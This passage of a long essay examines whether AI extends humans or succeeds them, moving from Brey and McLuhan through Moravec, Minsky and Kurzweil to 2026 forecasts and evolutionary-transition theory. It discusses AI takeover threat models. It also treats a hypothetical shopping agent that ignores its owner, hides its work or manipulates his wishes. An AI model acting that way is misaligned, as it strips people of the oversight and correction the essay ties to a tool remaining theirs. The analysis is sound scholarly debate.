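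The third case is a shopkeeper who tells an AI agent to cut the cost of packaging and then goes on holiday for a week. The agent compares prices, writes to suppliers, drops one and signs a contract with another. It differs from older tools because it sets itself smaller goals that the shopkeeper never mentioned. A fishing net left out overnight also works unsupervised, but it cannot choose another way of catching fish.

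Under Brey's thesis, the agent is still an extension, as a human manager would be, as long as it carries out the shopkeeper's intentions. But it could follow his instructions and still go against one of his intentions, as it did if the supplier it dropped was an old friend he would never have abandoned. Rothenberg's theory faces the same difficulty, and the agent also uses more of the judgment that Rothenberg thought was beyond technology.

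Lawson's account only partly fits the agent. The agent lets the shop do things it otherwise could not, but technology in his sense also requires people to actively harness the device, and the shopkeeper does very little during that week. Some of the agent's power also resembles a passport's, because the agent can place orders only if banks and suppliers recognise the shop's accounts.

The idea of the extended mind offers the clearest way to distinguish AI that extends a person from AI that doesn't. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that human cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Otto's notebook is part of his thinking, but Otto is still at the centre of it, while the shopkeeper on the beach may not think about packaging all week. The paper proposes that cognition could also centre on a machine that draws on people, which it calls human-extended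 machine cognition. If the agent messages the shopkeeper to ask whether a box fits on a shelf, he becomes one of its sources of information.

McLuhan regarded all technology as an extension of people, so under his theory the agent would still count as an extension even if it had locked the shopkeeper out of his own accounts.

### When an extension ends

Brey's link between a tool and a person's intentions suggests a test. A system is someone's extension as long as it would act differently if that person wanted something different. A calculator passes because its user can enter a different sum, and a chatbot passes if it will redraft the letter when asked. The agent passes if the shopkeeper can find out what it has done and correct or stop it. If it ignores him, hides its work or makes more decisions than he can follow, it becomes less of an extension and may stop being one. This is often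 a matter of degree. Someone who approves 400 decisions a day without reading them could still stop the system, but may never learn that there is a reason to stop it.

The person's wishes also have to guide the agent's actions, rather than the other way round. Rothenberg noticed that tools give people new intentions. An agent could persuade the shopkeeper that he wants whatever it is already doing. Its actions would then match his wishes, but he would no longer be directing it. Good advice changes people's minds too, so the test is whether he could have refused and the agent would have obeyed.

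AI can be an extension of one person but not of another. Brey points out that a seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from loss, and that jeans with a prominent logo also help the manufacturer sell more. A chatbot may likewise serve both its user and the company that runs it. If their interests conflict, the chatbot may stop being the user's extension while remaining the company's. McLuhan feared this would happen when private companies leased people's eyes and ears.

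In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) argues for a sharper break. He divides the history of technology into five stages, from simple extensions of the body to the artificial neural networks behind today's AI. He thinks these networks force us to reconsider what an instrument is, because they are partly autonomous, their users cannot see how they work, and their outputs are unpredictable. But a system can be opaque and unpredictable and still extend its user. A shepherd cannot see into his sheepdog's brain or always predict what it will do, but the dog extends his power over the sheep if it comes when he whistles. Autonomy matters more, but only when the system acts against its user's wishes or in ways the user cannot correct.

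A system can fail this test without being a successor. A runaway lawnmower, for example, serves nobody's intentions, but it has not started a separate lineage that could replace humanity.

### How scholars apply McLuhan to AI

Scholars who follow McLuhan have mostly treated AI as another medium. *Special Issue introduction* (2024), an editorial in the journal *Explorations in Media Ecology*, concludes that generative AI tools are media. In *The Evolutionary Chain of Eight Forms of Language* (2023), the physicist Robert Logan, who had worked with McLuhan, traces a sequence that starts with speech and writing and ends with search engines and AI applications. In that sequence, AI is a development of human language, like mathematics and the internet before it.

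Barrientos-Báez, Barceló-Sánchez and Caldevilla-Domínguez (2026), in *Updating McLuhan*, call AI "the ultimate extension of the human mind". They apply McLuhan's four laws and concentrate on reversal. AI is meant to strengthen thought, but they argue that people who rely on it too much may lose memory, attention and critical thinking. They call this passive state "cognitive sedentarism", by analogy with a body that gets no exercise. McLuhan would have called this loss of abilities an amputation.

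They compare concepts, so their prediction is only as good as the research they cite. A 2011 study they cite describes the "Google effect", in which people remember how to find information instead of the information itself. New Scientist describes similar research in museums, where visitors who photograph the exhibits rely on their phones instead of their memory. These findings about memory make it plausible that people will also stop practising skills they hand to AI, but they do not show that reasoning declines in the same way.

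The psychologist Howard Gardner (2025), revisiting McLuhan, considers an AI that can do every human task at least as well as the most talented people. He imagines some people handing everything over to it, others refusing it entirely, and a third group choosing case by case, perhaps letting it do their taxes but writing to their children themselves. He expects those who accept it completely to lose some abilities or fail to pass them on, although new ones may appear. Leroi-Gourhan had similarly feared the loss of manual skill.

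Several of these scholars also doubt that McLuhan's categories are adequate. *McLuhan Today* (2025), a literature review, concludes that his framework underestimates media that behave somewhat like agents. Barrientos-Báez and colleagues say that AI is an agent as well as a tool and that his categories need thorough revision. AI can be both an agent and an extension in Brey's sense, as a servant is. But McLuhan's usual examples, such as the wheel and clothing, have no plans that could differ from their users' plans.

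### Braga and Logan's case against a takeover

Logan had earlier used McLuhan to argue that machines cannot become our successors. In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) reject the idea of a technological singularity, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers until they far surpass humans and take over. They say that AI "extends human intelligence" but is not a form of intelligence.

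They rely mainly on McLuhan's distinction between a figure and its ground, the surroundings that give it meaning. A smoking chimney, for example, was once a sign of progress and is now a sign of pollution. They argue that human logic has a ground of emotion, experience and purpose, while a computer has only the logic. In their view, a computer has no sense of self, so it cannot have goals, curiosity or values of its own. Without emotions it has no motive to do anything, so they consider fears of a takeover baseless. They compare believers in the singularity to Narcissus, entranced by a reflection of their own rationality.

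They admit that their list of what makes up intelligence is subjective, and that they want to protect the human qualities they value. That aim is reasonable, but the list makes part of their argument true by definition. If intelligence requires joy and humour, a machine without them is not intelligent, however well it reasons, but it might still run factories, laboratories and armies better than people do.

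The premise that has held up worst is that computers are bound by step-by-step logic and therefore cannot imagine anything new. Today's language models learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, in some cases with new constructions. A new proof within existing mathematics does not meet Braga and Logan's highest standard, Einstein's replacement of the assumptions of classical physics, but it refutes their claim that logic can only restate what people already know.

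They also argued that computers succeed only in closed systems with fixed rules, such as games. They thought perhaps the biggest challenge to their scepticism was a program that learned Go by playing against itself for three days, then won all 100 games against an earlier champion program. The program was Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which they wrongly credited to OpenAI. They answered that life, unlike Go, is an open system. Agents that write software and use live websites now work in open systems, although they make mistakes.

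Braga and Logan thought that an astute questioner could easily unmask a computer in a Turing test, in which a person tries to tell from a text conversation whether they are talking to a human or a machine. They suggested asking whether it had ever been in love, or about the saddest moment of its life. Vacura cites a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test". A model can answer such questions by inventing a past, so Braga and Logan were wrong about how easily they would expose a machine. But passing does not show that the model has loved anyone, and an invented past fits Braga and Logan's description of the test as a measure of whether a programmer can fool a human, not of intelligence.

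Another premise, that a machine's curiosity and decision-making could not exceed those of its programmers, was already weak in 2017. Programmers had by then built chess and Go programs that played far better than they did, and nothing in the argument explains why a machine could surpass its programmers in skill but not in curiosity or decision-making.

Progress in AI has done much less to test the claims that computers have no self and no feelings. A system can talk about feelings it does not have, and solving a hard problem does not show whether it has feelings or a self. But the argument against a takeover also depends on the claim that a system without feelings cannot pursue a goal. Braga and Logan cite a patient who lost his emotions through brain damage and could no longer make decisions, though he kept his knowledge and intelligence. His case is evidence about how human brains make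 decisions, but it does not show that every possible system needs emotions to do so. AI agents already choose steps towards a goal and change their plans when a step fails, whether or not they feel anything. George Eliot's narrator had imagined machines that displaced people without being conscious.

If their goals always came from people, machines might never try to take over for themselves, but people could still lose control to whoever set those goals. Braga and Logan raise this danger when they ask what would happen if terrorists or a rogue state built or captured a super-intelligent computer. A computer that obeyed them would be an extension in Brey's sense, and it could still displace everyone else.

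## Robots as humanity's descendants, 1988 to 2010

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take humanity's place and looked forward to it. His book *Mind Children* (1988) opens with a prediction, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years". Moravec thought people should regard these robots as their offspring. Such forecasts alarmed others, including the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 for giving up some of the research.

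### Genetic takeover

Moravec took the term "genetic takeover" from the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first genes on Earth were clay crystals. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* collects other scientists' accounts of the idea. Clay crystals grow in mineral-rich water, break up, and grow again from the pieces. If the pieces kept the original crystal's pattern of flaws, and some patterns grew faster than others, clay could have evolved by natural selection. Clays that helped produce useful organic molecules would have had an advantage. RNA, one of those molecules, may at first have only stabilised the clay, but it stored information far more efficiently and eventually replicated without it.

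The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected the theory, partly because nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies agreed that it had very little experimental support but considered the principle of genetic takeover sound. Moravec needed only this principle, that one carrier of heredity can replace an earlier one that helped it get started.

Moravec argued that a second takeover is under way. People inherit genes and also a growing body of culture, stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on human bodies, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it each year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He concluded that our DNA will then "find itself out of a job" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes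 from Hans Moravec’s* *Mind Children*). Medawar had described the same two systems of heredity in 1959, but in his account culture always passed through human brains.

Some researchers think that genes would prevent this. In a passage quoted on the blog On Memetics, they argue that if culture spreads at the expense of genes, selection will favour people who are choosier about what they learn, so genes keep culture "on a leash". The blog replies that selection against a takeover does not guarantee that the takeover will fail. The reply is persuasive in this case, because this selection acts only on human learners and only over many generations, so it does not restrain machines that learn from other machines.

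The comparison with clay is less comforting than Moravec made it sound. In Cairns-Smith's theory, RNA got its start from clay and then did without it. RNA did not copy the clay's patterns, so nobody would call it clay's descendant. Machines that took over human culture would inherit much more from us than RNA did from clay, but a takeover can happen without that inheritance.

In his *New Yorker* review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), Brad Leithauser observed that Moravec was asking readers to redraw the tree of life so that its main division would no longer be between plants and animals. Moravec also thought he could estimate when machines would overtake animals, which Butler had no way of doing when he proposed a kingdom of machines in 1863.

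### The computing power of a brain

Moravec (1989) explains in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, that he began with the retina because scientists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image about ten times a second, for example on whether the patch contains an edge or a movement. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina was doing the work of

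1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate for the retina was 1 billion instructions per second, about the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. The cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years since the beginning of the century. At that rate, supercomputers would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and personal computers, then about a million times too weak, would match it in forty.

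Scaling by neurons instead of using the compromise would have made Moravec's estimate ten times smaller, and scaling by volume would have made it ten times larger. Either choice would have shifted his forecast by less than seven years, the time his trend takes to produce a tenfold increase in computing power. He took a greater risk in assuming that the rest of the brain does work similar to that of the retina, a thin sheet of cells that processes images.

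Moravec had already been wrong about dates. In 1978, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines might match humans within about a decade. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his early timetable assumed an Apollo-scale effort, which never came. In the 1990s he switched to scaling by volume, which raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion instructions per second. But computing costs had started to fall faster, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2030. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

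The hardware for Moravec's original estimate arrived early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed more than 10 trillion operations per second and cost about six million dollars. By Moravec's 1988 calculation, it matched the power of a human brain, but nobody knew how to make it think like one. Moravec pointed out that such machines were not available for robotics. He had argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves as fast as its researchers get better hardware. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, in that case, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

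Hanson's question shows that Moravec had left out the supply of ideas. Today's AI depends on enormous computing power, as Moravec expected, but it uses that power to run artificial neural networks, which he thought in 1989 worked best for simple learning like that of slugs. He had put his hopes in robots that would acquire the abilities of animals in roughly the order animals evolved them.

### The robot surgeon

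In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec wrote of the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in everything. He did not want to be left behind, so he proposed that people join the machines by moving their minds into computers.

In the operation he described, the patient lies awake with an open skull while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain. The surgeon writes a program that simulates this tissue, runs it on a nearby computer and corrects it until its signals match those of the real cells almost perfectly. The patient can then hold down a button to replace the tissue's output with the program's. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new one.

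A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the scene horrific. In 1929, Bernal had imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells, but Moravec added the button, which lets patients check for themselves that they are surviving.

The patient's report is a weaker check than it appears, because the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did. The patient would report no difference even if the program contributed nothing to their experience. Once the last layer of tissue was replaced, the computer alone would produce the reports. Moravec's defenders can reply that the body constantly replaces the molecules in a living brain, and nobody thinks this kills them. That reply works only if a mind depends on the pattern of signals and not on the kind of material that carries them, which the two sides dispute.

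Moravec also noted that the program could run on several machines, producing two or more "thinking, feeling versions" of the patient. These versions would go on to lead different lives, so it is hard to see how each could be the same person who had the operation. He also expected minds to trade memories until everyone remembered "mostly other people's experiences". Someone who had the operation to survive might therefore eventually cease to exist as a distinct person.

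### Humanity in retirement

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) predicts four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, starting in 2000, would have the brainpower of reptiles, and later generations would match mammals in 2010, primates in 2020 and humans in 2030. Robots would take over farming and manufacturing, and for a time most people would earn a living by entertaining one another. That could not last, because robots would not spend their earnings on entertainment, so money would accumulate with the owners of the robot industries. Moravec thought voters would respond by taxing those industries and gradually lowering the pension age "towards birth". He called the result the long, comfortable retirement of the original human race.

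In Moravec's account, people would stay in charge because only they could vote. Robot companies would have laws built into their characters, including a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional rules against harming humans, and honest companies would jointly suppress any that went wrong. Moravec saw little reason to feel guilty about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth, but would receive money to help them settle in space.

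Moravec expected former humans and former companies, which he called Exes, to redesign themselves without limit in space. Those that fell behind would probably be consumed by their neighbours, and he thought this might be the usual fate of people who left Earth too late. Each Ex would keep a basic constitution that it rarely changed. These constitutions would serve as "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world", because Exes with better ones would become more common.

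In 1989 Moravec wrote that culture would break free of its "limiting Darwinian roots", but by 1994 he thought natural selection would still ultimately determine what survives, because even a superintelligence cannot foresee everything. He still expected most Exes to be decent, since beings that live for ever and remember everyone they deal with have good reason to protect their reputations. But it is unclear why they would care what retired humans on Earth thought of them.

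### Minsky's answer and the word "children"

The best-known statement of the idea is *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a *Scientific American* article by Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research. Minsky answered the title's question, "Yes, but they will be our children," and adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children".

Minsky started from the limits of human bodies and brains. He cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, which found that people retain no more than about two bits of information per second. Someone learning at that rate for twelve hours a day would take in about three billion bits in a century, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky therefore expected people to add devices to their brains and eventually to replace every part. When he presented these ideas to several audiences, at least three-quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives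 were already too long.

Minsky concluded that it makes little sense to speak of "us" and "them", because we will turn ourselves into machines. This is reasonable for people who replace their own brains piece by piece, but it does not follow for machines that engineers build from scratch. Minsky used the term "mind-children" for both.

Whether robots built from scratch would be our descendants depends on what has to be passed on. Biologists usually define descent by genes, and by that definition robots would not qualify. But adopted children are their parents' children without inheriting their genes.

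Moravec argued that robots would be our descendants because they would inherit our culture. His argument has grown stronger since 1988, now that developers train AI on an enormous body of human writing. But heirs to a culture can also conquer the people who created it. The Romans absorbed Greek philosophy and art after conquering Greece, and they also enslaved Greeks.

Values matter more to the hopes people attach to the word "descendants". Parents who leave a house to their daughter usually trust her to care about some of the things they cared about. A daughter who rejects all their values is still their daughter, so descent doesn't require shared values, but without them the inheritance is much less reassuring. Minsky recognised that somebody would have to choose what the mind-children were like, and asked who should decide, which is still an open question. In November 2026 the podcaster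 Dwarkesh Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in which Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed, among other things, whether superintelligence will resemble "descendants or invaders". They disagreed about how much weight to give to the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice.

The remaining test, causal origin, is too easy to pass. Minsky appealed to it when he wrote that we owe our minds to every creature that took part in evolution, and robots would certainly pass it, since people would have made them. But the venereal tumour that spreads among dogs also passes, because it came from a dog, and nobody thinks that dogs should welcome it as a child.

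Even if robots pass some of these tests, the family comparison is incomplete, because children usually outlive parents who would have died anyway, whereas machines that displaced humanity would also displace its human children. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and others have since used the comparison to defend AI succession, and the same objection applies to their arguments.

### Kelly's technium and Blackmore's third replicator

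Minsky assumed that people would choose what their mind-children were like. Two later writers suggested that technology might develop in its own way, whatever people chose.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word "technium" for the whole interconnected system of technology. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argued that the technium has tendencies of its own, such as growing more complex and more diverse, which people can influence but not stop. He did not mean that it has conscious desires. Part of his evidence was that inventors often invent the same thing independently, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. This suggests that the telephone would have appeared without Bell, but it is weak evidence that technology has aims apart from those of inventors, because inventors with the same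 parts and the same problem will often find the same solution.

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore, who contributed to Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), described technology as carrying a third replicator, or kind of information that gets copied. The first is genes, and the second is memes, Richard Dawkins's word for the habits, songs and ideas that people copy from one another. In Blackmore's account, a third appears when machines take over copying information, varying it and selecting which versions survive. The versions most easily copied would spread, whether or not they helped people.

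Her idea makes Moravec's takeover easier to test, because one can look for each of the three steps. Computers have long copied information without human help, and AI systems now produce many variations of it. People still control selection more than the other two steps. A program may select which of a thousand videos to promote, but usually by predicting what people will watch.

### Kurzweil's epochs and curves

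The American inventor Ray Kurzweil treated acceleration as a law. In a 2005 book he divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, information was stored in the structures of physics and chemistry, then in DNA, then in brains and then in technology. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads through it. Moravec had ended *After Life* with much the same picture, and both resemble Teilhard's Omega.

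The epochs are not stages of evolution in Lewontin's sense, because most of the atoms and molecules in the first epoch do not reproduce. Later epochs also do not replace earlier ones, since most living things still have no brain.

Kurzweil calls the process behind the epochs the law of accelerating returns. He wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation. Each improvement makes further improvements easier, so progress is exponential. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people expect the future to be much like the present, and calculated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, instead of 100.

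A simple doubling series gives nearly the same figure. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each of the century's ten decades counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Half of this falls in the 2090s. The total also depends on how one counts. Using the rate at the start of each decade gives 10,230 years, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives nearly 15,000. A bigger problem is that these precise totals use a unit, the "year of progress", that nobody has defined. McLuhan's millions of years in seconds have the same problem.

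Kurzweil also supported his law with charts of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. The pattern depends on which events one picks. Someone in 2001 might list farming, movable type, the aeroplane and the World Wide Web, which appeared roughly 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier, and conclude that change was speeding up. Someone in 1801 could have concluded the same from farming, gunpowder, the steam engine and vaccination. Such lists favour recent events because people know more about them and find more of them important. Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled and finding the same trend, but those people were also looking back from the present.

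Kurzweil's charts of computing costs avoid this problem, because nobody has to judge which calculations were historic. They are good evidence that computing became exponentially cheaper for a century, but not that intelligence, or progress in general, grew at the same rate. He was also too optimistic about what cheap computing would lead to, and when. He predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and eyeglasses would write images directly onto people's retinas.

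### The old dates and the forecasts of 2026

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that AI will manage "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the second event the Singularity.

These dates no longer look extreme beside those of AI researchers. In Patel's debate, Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that AIs more competent than any human expert would exist before 2029, and he expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the chance of such AIs by then at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kurzweil's 2029 falls between Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040, and Moravec had expected robots with human-level reasoning in the decade ending in 2040. Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*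 (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. In an interview Patel published in November 2026, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nothing slowed development.

The forecasts are about different things. A system that was better than any expert at research but unable to clean a kitchen would pass Kokotajlo's test and fail Kurzweil's. Moravec argued in 1994 that reasoning was easier for machines than seeing and moving because our ancestors had evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but rational thought over perhaps less than 100,000. He was right about this gap but too optimistic about robots, since he expected them to be cleaning some homes by 2010. In late 2026, Erdil was still only predicting that AI-controlled robots would fold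 laundry at roughly human speed in the following year.

The reasons for the forecasts have changed too. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly extrapolated the price of hardware. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about software, especially whether AIs with a fixed supply of computers could improve themselves fast enough to make ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thought there was a 10 to 20% chance of this happening within three years. If Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 turns out to be right, that won't by itself show that he was right to base it on hardware prices.

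Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil earlier expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to transform economic growth. That is a different question from full automation, so the two dates are only loosely comparable.

Kurzweil considers the Singularity inevitable, while Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence much sooner, does not think its outcome is fixed. He said people would probably lose control to AI within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies".

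## Merging into one evolving unit, 1995 to 2026

In 1929, Bernal imagined that brains joined by wire or radio would act as a single organism. Biologists have since developed a theory of how separate living things become one, to explain events that mostly happened long before there were people. Some of them now apply it to humans and AI. A few leaders of technology companies have recommended merging with machines as a way to survive them.

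The theory comes from Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*. Animals and plants are clearly more complex than single-celled organisms, but the two biologists saw no theoretical reason to expect living things to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. They suggested that complexity had increased through a few major transitions, each of which changed how life stores and transmits information. In a book published the same year, they also noted that units that could reproduce independently before a transition could often do so afterwards only as parts of a larger whole.

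Some events fit only one of these two descriptions. Language changed how people pass on information, but speakers could still have children outside a larger unit. Much of the disagreement over whether humans and AI are merging comes from writers using different descriptions.

### What the mitochondrion gave up

The origin of the complex cell fits both descriptions. It began with two microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon, which looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), one engulfed or invaded the other. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. The mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, so it can no longer live alone. The archaeon's descendants came to rely on mitochondria for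 energy, so they lost their independence too. Biologists call this kind of union "egalitarian" because the partners are unrelated, even though these two did not end up equal.

Once the bacterium lived inside the cell, its descendants could reach the next generation only if the cell survived and divided, so a bacterium that multiplied fast enough to kill its host would also end its own line. Some conflict remained, as in the poky strain of mould that Lewontin described, where abnormal mitochondria crowd out normal ones. Rainey notes that inheriting mitochondria from only one parent helps limit such conflicts. If children received them from both parents, two lines would compete inside the same cells, and harmful mutations could spread by helping one line beat the other.

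### Bytes and base pairs

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argued in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) that digital technology is bringing about a comparable transition. They estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital data in 2014, a total that had doubled roughly every two and a half years for three decades. One byte can record four base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, so the genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would fit into about 10¹⁹ bytes, a five-hundredth of the digital total.

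The DNA in all the cells on Earth is a much larger store, about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs or 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings and colleagues calculated that digital storage, growing by 30 to 38% a year, would rival it in about 110 years. At the higher rate the sum works out as

5 × 10²¹ × 1.38¹¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁷ bytes.

At 30% growth a year, digital information would take about 135 years to match the information in the biosphere. Either figure assumes more than a century of unbroken exponential growth, which Gillings and colleagues acknowledged would require more energy or a major technical advance. By their figures, the biosphere held more than two quadrillion times as much information as digital storage, although their abstract said digital information had already reached "a similar magnitude".

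Counting bytes is a poor way to tell whether something is evolving. Every cell in an oak carries essentially the same genome, so most of the world's DNA consists of copies. A film saved on a million phones takes up a million times the space but is still one film. A better sign of evolution is that some digital items multiply at the expense of others. As examples, Gillings and colleagues noted that people share some posts while others remain single copies, and that computer viruses compete with antivirus software.

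They concluded that a major transition merging technology, biology and society is already under way. Their evidence included cochlear implants, which let deaf children hear, and the one in three American marriages that began online. They have a good case if a major transition only requires a new way of storing and transmitting information. But a couple who met through a dating site can have children without it, and their children do not inherit it. In Macquarie University's *Man vs Wi-Fi*, Gillings warned that any symbiosis can turn parasitic, with one partner doing much better than the other.

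### Culture overtaking genes

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine think an evolutionary transition began long before computers. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), they reviewed evidence on how genes and culture affect each other and concluded that culture is taking over from genes as the main way humans inherit adaptations. They also think this is shifting evolution from individuals to groups, because people hold and use culture together.

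The two researchers explain why culture is faster in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. They start from the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait will change under selection, and divide it by the length of a generation:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the rate of change in the trait, and h² is the share of its variation that is heritable. S measures how far the individuals chosen as parents, or as teachers, differ from the average. G is the generation time, which for human genes is two or three decades. For culture it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. If h² and S were the same for both, a skill passed on every year would change 25 times as fast as a trait passed on every 25 years. But the equation does not show that the faster change is useful.

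Better evidence comes from cases in which culture solved a problem that natural selection would otherwise have acted on. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which describes Waring and Wood's 2025 paper in *BioScience*, mentions glasses and caesarean sections. Culture can also direct genetic change, as dairy farming did by favouring adults who could digest milk. But genes have sometimes held culture back. Waring and Wood suggest that the best evidence is the nearly two million years in which stone tools hardly changed, probably because our ancestors had not yet evolved the capacity for more complex culture.

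The pair propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. One is culture's share of the differences between people that culture and genes together explain. The other is the share of differences in fitness that depends on which group people belong to. The first measure could be misleading. If everyone on Earth received equally good medical care, culture would explain less of the remaining difference in people's health, so the measure would fall even though people might depend on medicine more than ever.

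The claim about groups is the most disputed part of the theory. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) objects that human societies do not reproduce as units. The objection builds on work by the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes selection for lasting, growing and reproducing. McShea argues that only selection for reproducing produces the complex adaptations of a true individual. An empire that absorbs its neighbour has grown but not reproduced. McShea also points out that people's roles in society are mostly reversible. A baker can retrain as a nurse, but a liver cell in a healthy body does not become a brain cell.

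Waring and Wood expect human societies to become "superorganisms" only in the far future, if at all, but their claim about inheritance doesn't depend on that prediction. If people's lives depend more and more on what they learn from others, then AI systems that store, select and teach this material will have a growing part in human inheritance.

### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

In September 2025 Paul Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg asked in the journal *PNAS* whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual, meaning a unit on which selection acts as a whole, not just a new way of storing information. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of their article, which describes an AI that is spread throughout society, learns from humanity and gradually comes to shape it. Competition would favour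 systems that lasted and coordinated people well, though the AI would not reproduce.

In this arrangement, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI already influences whom people choose as partners and what education and jobs they get. People train AI, which then changes how they behave. They also rely on it for memory and decisions, so they may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

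A theory of this kind has to explain how selection can act on a pair before the pair reproduces as a unit. Rainey proposed in his 2023 paper that outside conditions can make this possible at first, which he called ecological scaffolding. His example is a pond in which each reed carries its own mat of microbes. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat drift over and start a new one that resembles the mat they came from. Mats then have offspring and compete with one another, although the microbes have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group.

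Rainey also reported an experiment with two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. The experimenters put equal amounts of both into 60 small wells, and the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 wells that were furthest from yellow and started two new wells from each of the other 30, using about 100 cells for each. After 35 rounds, the wells still contained both strains. When the experimenters instead chose wells at random, the green cells, which grew faster, took over completely. Selection on whole communities had therefore preserved both strains when one would otherwise have replaced the other.

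The bacteria stayed together only because the experimenters chose the winners every two days. But mathematical models suggest that, with enough rounds of such selection, partners can evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable even after selection stops.

Rainey imagined a law that would play the experimenters' role for humans and AI. It would require everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy their device's contents onto a new one for each child. The AI would not need to be inside the body or the genes. Rainey worried that a government or religious group could use such a system to spread algorithms that served its own interests.

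### Which conditions are missing

Natural selection can act on pairs of humans and AIs only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions. The pairs already vary, since people use different AI systems and the systems adapt to their users. These differences plausibly affect how many children people have. Rainey argues that phones already affect fitness by influencing health and the choice of partners, but he does not measure how much.

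Inheritance is mostly missing. Rainey points to parents who hand down phones or share their subscriptions, but a child who uses a chatbot usually gets the same model as everyone else in the class. The company that runs it will probably replace it many times before the child is old enough to have children. Parents might pass on their settings and saved conversations, but these would have to survive those changes and still make a difference.

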